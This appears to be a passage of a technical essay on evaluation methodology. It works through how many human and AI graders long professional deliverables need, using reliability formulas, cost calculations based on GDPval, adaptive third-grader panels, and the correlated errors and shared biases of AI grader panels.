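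Adding items generally helped more than adding raters per item when the aim was to match the majority vote. When the aim was to capture the whole range of opinion, only adding raters helped, and reliable results often needed more than ten per item. Korn and Welty found that about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if divided well between items and raters, which allows fewer than 100 items when each has more than ten raters.

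The reason for adding raters probably applies to long reports too, but the figure of ten may not. Short comments are quick to rate, and people judging offensiveness draw more on personal belief than accountants judging a spreadsheet do.

AI graders would be a cheaper way to estimate a split if they disagreed in the same proportions as people do. Li and colleagues tested this with 32 AI models on three short language-reasoning tasks for which many human labels were available. They measured the gap between the panel's split and the human one, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would have come equally close. If m people each give a label, the expected squared error is

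(1 − sum of the squared shares of each label) / m

For a memo that 60% of people pass and 40% fail, the numerator is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16, or 0.48. If a panel of AI graders reports 88% passes and 12% fails, its squared error is 0.28² + 0.28², or about 0.16. For this memo, the whole panel therefore estimates the split about as accurately as three people would (0.48/0.16).

In the tests, the 32 models together described the human split about as well as 2.3, 3.4 or 3.75 people would, depending on the task. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would match only 2.4 to 4.0 people, because the models tend to err in the same direction. If this also holds for long deliverables, five human graders would describe a split better than any number of such models. The Thai study gives some reason to expect this, since most of its AI graders sided with the majority.

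Disagreement among experts also affects how to check an AI grader against them. If experts divide six to four, scoring the AI grader against the majority verdict penalises it for agreeing with four experts. Nagl recommends accepting a set of grades where several are defensible, and cites a study in which AI graders selected using forced single labels performed up to 31% worse. But if the set includes grades that were human mistakes, the AI grader gets credit for repeating them. Kraus and Kroll likewise reject the idea that every label is equally valid, because some always come from carelessness. The organisers should therefore look at the reasons for the disagreement before they widen the set.

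When graders disagree, an examination board or a client still needs a decision, and the way the graders split can help it choose a rule for deciding. The 2021 NeurIPS conference took nearly every paper that either of its two committees accepted, which suits a conference that would rather admit a weak paper than lose a good one. A client about to spend millions buying a competitor might instead send a memo back whenever two graders raise the same serious objection. Either way, the record can include the vote and the dissenters' reason, as in "Pass, 6 of 10; four graders failed it because it has no bad-year projection".

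## How many graders a deliverable needs, and what they cost

The number of graders a deliverable needs depends on whether the organisers want to judge that one deliverable or estimate how good an AI system or a consultant is on average.

### A verdict on one deliverable

The Spearman–Brown formula uses the reliability of a single grader to calculate how many graders are needed to reach a target reliability. The table applies it to the reviewers of German case solutions (single-grader reliability 0.63), the US law professors (0.58) and GDPval's professionals (0.39, estimated from their agreement rate).

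| Single-grader reliability | Graders for a panel reliability of 0.8 | Graders for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.58 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.39 | 7 | 15 |

Raising the target from 0.8 to 0.9 always multiplies the number of graders by 2.25 before rounding. The GDPval row is the least certain. Other assumptions about ties and win rates gave values from 0.35 to 0.42, which require six to eight graders for the 0.8 target and 13 to 17 for the 0.9 target.

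Patwardhan and colleagues reported that an expert took 109 minutes on average to review a GDPval deliverable, at a cost of $86, while doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361.

| Reviews of one deliverable | Expert time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 hours | $86 |
| 3 | 5.5 hours | $258 |
| 4 | 7.3 hours | $344 |
| 7 | 12.7 hours | $602 |
| 15 | 27.3 hours | $1,290 |
| Doing the task | 6.7 hours | $361 |

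Four reviews already take longer than the work itself. Seven, the number for a reliability of 0.8, take almost twice as long.

These prices are rough. The review time comes from monitoring software and covers only the first time an expert graded a task, so repeat gradings were probably quicker. The dollar figures use median wages, which Patwardhan and colleagues say probably understate the cost of such experienced people. Professionals reported their own working times, and the study also lists a mean of 9.5 hours for these 220 tasks. At that mean, it takes six reviews to exceed the time spent doing the task.

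Reviewing costs also determine whether using AI saves money. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who has GPT-5 try a task, reviews the result, and does the task unaided if the result isn't good enough. GPT-5's work beat the human's 39% of the time and cost less than a dollar per task, so the expected cost is

$86 + 0.61 × $361 = $306

That is about 15% less than the $361 for doing the task without AI. A second reviewer raises the cost to $392, which is more than doing the task without AI. With k reviewers, using AI saves money only if its work is good enough in more than 86k/361 of cases, which is 24% for one reviewer, 48% for two, 71% for three and 95% for four. The best system in 2026 won or tied about 74% of comparisons, so three reviewers would barely pay for themselves even with that system.

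The calculation is a little unfair to AI, because Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the time someone would normally spend reviewing a human's work. They also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which is the main reason to want a second reviewer.

### A comparison of two systems

When the aim is to estimate a system's average quality, each deliverable is only a sample of what the system can do. Suppose the merit of its deliverables varies with variance V, a single grader's error has variance E, and k graders judge each of n deliverables. The variance of the system's average score is

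(V + E/k) / n

More deliverables shrink both parts, while more graders shrink only the second. But a new deliverable may cost more than a new grader. Let C be the cost of obtaining an item, meaning a task and a deliverable to grade, and G the cost of one grading. A budget B then pays for n = B / (C + kG) items, and the variance becomes

(V + E/k) × (C + kG) / B = (VC + EG + kVG + EC/k) / B

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on k. One grows with k and the other shrinks, and their product is always the same, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

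kVG = EC/k, so k = √((C × E) / (G × V))

The best number of graders per item is the square root of item cost times error variance, divided by grading cost times item variance.

Based on GDPval's figures, C is $361 and G is $86 if each new task needs a professional to produce the human version. With a single-grader reliability of 0.39, V is 39% of the variance in scores and E is 61%, so k is √((361 × 0.61) / (86 × 0.39)), or 2.6. The table shows what a budget of $100,000 would buy for a system that wins 39% of comparisons.

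| Graders per task | Tasks | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 223 | 3.3 points |
| 2 | 187 | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 161 | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 141 | 3.0 points |
| 7 | 103 | 3.3 points |
| 15 | 60 | 4.1 points |

Two, three or four graders per task are all close to optimal for estimating the system's performance. But hiring 15 per task, enough for a reliable verdict on each deliverable, gives the least precise estimate of the system.

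When the tasks already exist, however, the best design is one grader per task and as many tasks as possible. Having GPT-5 attempt an existing GDPval task costs less than a dollar, and the formula gives 0.1 graders per task, which in practice means one. OpenAI's nine gradings on each of 220 tasks give a standard error of about 2.2 points. One grading on each of the benchmark's 1,320 tasks would reduce it to 1.3 points with a third fewer gradings, if graders agreed equally well on the other tasks.

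Comparing two systems on the same tasks raises the best number of graders per deliverable. A task that is hard for both systems lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out of the difference between them, and only the variation that the systems don't share counts in V. If they share half of the variation, the best number of graders rises by a factor of √2, from 2.6 to 3.6 in the example with new tasks.

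### Evidence for one grader per item

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 machine translation systems translating into German and 13 translating into Chinese, with three translators marking each document. They then drew many smaller studies from these ratings and calculated how often a repeated study would rank systems in the same order as the original, counting only pairs of systems that had differed significantly the first time.

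Studies with one rating on each of n documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on each of n/2 documents. It helps to explain this that graders who often disagree about individual deliverables can still agree closely about which system is better. Two translators who graded the Chinese output put about 65% of pairs of systems in the same order on a single document, ignoring ties, but agreed on about 93% of pairs over all the documents both had graded.

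A 2015 study by Yvette Graham and others, cited by Riley and colleagues, found that scoring an individual translation accurately takes at least 15 ratings from non-expert crowd workers.

The documents were mostly short, and news articles to translate cost almost nothing, so the formula would also have recommended one grader. Riley and colleagues warn that other tasks may have different sources of error. They also studied only rankings of systems, which don't show whether any of the systems is good enough to use.

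In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) reach the same conclusion mathematically for a simpler case. Annotators sort items into two categories, and their labels serve as the answer key for deciding which of two classifiers (systems that do the same sorting) is more accurate. The paper compares collecting one label each for many items with collecting several labels each for fewer items and taking the majority.

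If each label is right with probability q, the better classifier's measured lead on the test is, on average, its true lead multiplied by 2q − 1. With q = 0.8, the measured lead averages 60% of the true lead. A majority of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the average measured lead to 79% of the true lead, or 1.32 times the lead measured with single labels.

But at three labels per item, the same number of labels covers a third as many items, which makes the random variation in the measured lead √3, or about 1.73, times as large. The signal would have to grow by the same factor to make up for this, and a majority of three multiplies it by only 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. One label per item is therefore better as long as labels are right more often than not.

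This argument is simplified. Dorner and Hardt prove the result for sufficiently large budgets, and they found no exception when they checked nearly five billion combinations of smaller values by computer. They note that the result may fail when, for example, items are expensive or annotators' errors favour the worse classifier. They also exclude studies that aim to measure one system's accuracy precisely.

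Long deliverables usually fall under the first exception. If a new GDPval task costs $361 and each grading costs $86, using three graders per task costs 1.38 times as much as using one. To justify that cost, the signal has to grow by a factor of only √1.38, or 1.18, and with q = 0.8 it grows by a factor of 1.32. At that accuracy, three graders are a better use of the budget than one when a new item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a grading.

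### Evidence for more graders per item

Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. In their simulations at Google, adding raters was worthwhile for capturing the range of opinion but not for matching the majority vote. Their datasets included 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety.

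*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) used seven datasets and found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could make a comparison between two systems more reproducible than collecting fewer ratings on more items.

The simulations tested a different question from the translation study, which explains the apparent contradiction. They compared two simulated systems, one that answered as the human raters did and one that answered slightly differently. Each system gave as many responses per item as there were human raters, so a larger panel also meant more responses from the systems. For a long deliverable, a 100-rater panel would require the AI to write the same report 100 times. The result applies best to studies of how opinions vary, and much less to an expert panel that grades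 one finished report.

These simulations also treated every rating as independent, although most raters judge many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this assumption matters using the toxicity comments, which the same raters had judged in batches of 20. They simulated a system with 30% of its responses altered at random and counted how many ratings it took to show that it was less accurate than the unaltered one. It took 500 ratings when they ignored who had rated what, and 2,500 when they kept the batches together.

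The researchers tried only a few budgets, so the true increase could be anywhere between twofold and tenfold. On the chatbot conversations, with 20% of responses altered, 25,000 ratings were enough when the simulation ignored raters' identities, but 50,000 were not enough when it tracked them.

One reason is that some graders are more severe than others. Suppose five graders each score 40 of a system's 200 reports, and the variance of the scores is 250, of which 50 comes from differences in severity between graders. Severity adds 50/5 = 10 to the variance of the system's average, because there are only five graders, and everything else adds 200/200 = 1. The average therefore has a standard error of √11, or 3.3 points. If all 200 scores were independent, it would be √(250/200), or 1.1 points. Having the same five people grade another 200 reports would barely reduce the 3.3-point error.

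Twenty graders with ten reports each would bring it down to 1.9 points, although each new grader has to train before starting. When the aim is to compare systems, a cheaper remedy is to have the same grader judge every system's work on a given task, so that the grader's severity affects all the systems alike and cancels out. Riley and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings compared with assigning translations to graders without that rule.

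### Hiring a third grader only when two disagree

Organisers who do need a verdict on each deliverable can often get one with fewer gradings. If the verdict is pass or fail, a third grader can change the majority only when the first two disagree, so the organisers need a third only in those cases. If the first two disagree on 30% of deliverables, the average is 2.3 graders per deliverable, and every verdict is the same as a full panel of three would have given. At GDPval's prices, this saves $60 and over an hour per deliverable on average.

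Larger panels can also stop once the remaining graders can't change the majority verdict. The table assumes that each grading costs $86 and that each grader is independently right 80% of the time, which means two graders disagree on 32% of deliverables.

| Largest panel | Average graders used | Right verdicts | Cost per deliverable | Extra cost per extra error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 80.0% | $86 | – |
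| 3 | 2.3 | 89.6% | $200 | $1,200 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 94.2% | $312 | $2,500 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 96.7% | $424 | $4,500 |

The last column can guide the choice of panel. Moving from one grader to a panel of up to three adds about $114 per deliverable and prevents an error in 9.6% of cases, which is roughly $1,200 per error prevented. The larger panel is worth paying for if a wrong verdict would cost the client more than that. By this measure, seven graders are too many for a routine market summary but worth the money for a memo on a multimillion-dollar purchase.

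Dorner and Hardt mention that this design might make several labels per item more competitive, but they don't analyse it. In practice, the third grader can start only after the first two finish, and should not learn that the case is disputed. GDPval allows three verdicts, so the third grader may produce a three-way split instead of a majority. The saving also shrinks when graders disagree more often, which is when a panel is most useful.

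If wrong passes do much more harm than wrong fails, organisers can save more grading by checking only the passes, as the Remote Labor Index did. When one grader passes 30% of deliverables and a second grader reads only those, each deliverable gets 1.3 gradings on average. If each grader wrongly passes 20% of bad work and their errors are independent, the two together pass only 4% of it. But if each also wrongly fails 20% of good work, together they fail 36% of it. That is acceptable when the author can revise and resubmit, but not in a final examination.

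### Hidden checks and second readings

Checking graders with hidden deliverables that already have agreed scores costs much less than adding a second grader. One check for every twenty deliverables adds 5% to the cost of grading, whereas a second grader doubles it. But a small campaign has too few checks to expose poor graders. If five graders share 200 reports and ten hidden checks, each gets only two checks, and a grader who matches the agreed verdict half the time has a one in four chance of passing both.

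A second reading of some reports can also be used to estimate how reliable the graders are. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels for a small sample at the start, to find ambiguities in the task before the main grading begins. Estimating how many graders to hire requires a fairly large sample. Regrading 40 of the 200 reports costs $3,440 at GDPval's prices. If the two sets of scores correlated at 0.39, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.09 to 0.63, so a reliability of 0.8 could take anywhere from three to 41 graders per report. With second readings of all 200 reports, the interval would be 0.27 to 0.50, or between four and 11 graders.

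Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender could plan for the lower end of such an interval because the 12 crowd workers who rated each drawing had only two quick questions to answer about it. They also wanted a score for every drawing, since they trained an automatic scorer on the results. If they had only wanted to rank the 14 AI systems, using fewer raters per drawing and more drawings would have been more efficient.

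### AI graders as extra votes

An AI grader costs far less than $86 per deliverable, but adding one to an expert panel may improve reliability only slightly. OpenAI's AI grader is one of the few whose value can be estimated for long professional work. Its chance-corrected agreement with an expert was about 0.28, compared with 0.39 between two experts. If its errors are independent of the experts' errors, its single-grader reliability is 0.28² / 0.39, or 0.20, and its vote adds about 0.4 times as much information as an expert's. Adding it to a panel of three experts would then raise the panel's reliability from 0.66 to 0.68.

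Each additional AI grader helps less than the last, because AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. In the opening example, an expert's error variance is 150. Suppose each AI grader's is 250, of which 150 comes from errors all the AI graders share and 100 from its own. The average of m AI graders then has an error variance of 150 + 100/m, which never falls below 150, so no number of them is more accurate than one expert.

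How the organisers combine the votes matters even more:

| Panel | Error variance | Panel reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 50 | 0.67 |
| Three experts and ten AI graders, one vote each | 97 | 0.51 |
| Three experts and ten AI graders, with the best weights | 38 | 0.72 |
| Four experts | 37.5 | 0.73 |

Giving every grader an equal vote almost doubles the error, because the ten AI graders share a mistake and outnumber the experts. The best weights treat the ten as a single grader and give their average about 24% of the total weight. To estimate these weights, organisers need experts and AI graders to judge some of the same deliverables.

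It is unknown how much error graders share on long deliverables, but they share a lot on short tasks. Li and colleagues also counted how often each of their 32 models missed the single accepted answer, and by that measure the models together provided only about two independent votes. Choosing models for variety helps a little. In panels of five or seven, replacing up to two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

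AI graders also differ in how well they detect differences in quality. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by extending the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into scores. The extended model multiplies the difference between two systems' scores by the grader's sensitivity. If one system scores 1 point higher, a grader with a sensitivity of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, while one with a sensitivity of 0.2 does so only 55% of the time. The model estimates the sensitivities and the scores together and gives little weight to graders who choose almost at random.

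In their simulations, the usual model, which treats graders as equal even when they are not, produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true score less than 95% of the time. The problem got worse as the number of comparisons grew, because more data narrowed the intervals around a wrong value.

But the method doesn't use correct answers, so it can only measure how well a grader fits the panel's overall ranking. Xu and colleagues point out that sensitivity is not a measure of correctness. If most of the AI graders prefer longer reports, the method will treat length as quality and give less weight to any grader that doesn't share that preference.

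### A bias that every grader shares

Human panels have the same weakness. If every grader gives polished reports 5 points too many, the average of 100 graders is still 5 points too high.

Averaging over many deliverables doesn't help either, and it makes a false conclusion more likely. Take two systems whose work is equally good, except that one produces more polished reports and gains 4 points from graders' shared preference. If scores within each system have a standard deviation of 12, the chance of wrongly finding the polished system significantly better is as follows:

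| Reports per system | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 points | 38% |
| 200 | 1.2 points | 92% |
| 800 | 0.6 points | Almost 100% |

If the attorneys who compared legal memos used length as a shortcut, a panel ten times as large would have taken it too.

Organisers can measure a suspected bias, such as a preference for careful formatting, by adding pairs of reports with the same content, one carefully formatted and one plain, and giving each version to different graders. If the formatted versions score 4 points higher on average, the bias is 4 points, which organisers can compare with the gap between two systems. They can also recruit graders who are unlikely to share the preference, such as the managers who will use the reports. If half the panel has no such bias, the average error from it falls from 4 points to 2, whereas adding more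 graders like the first ones would not reduce it.
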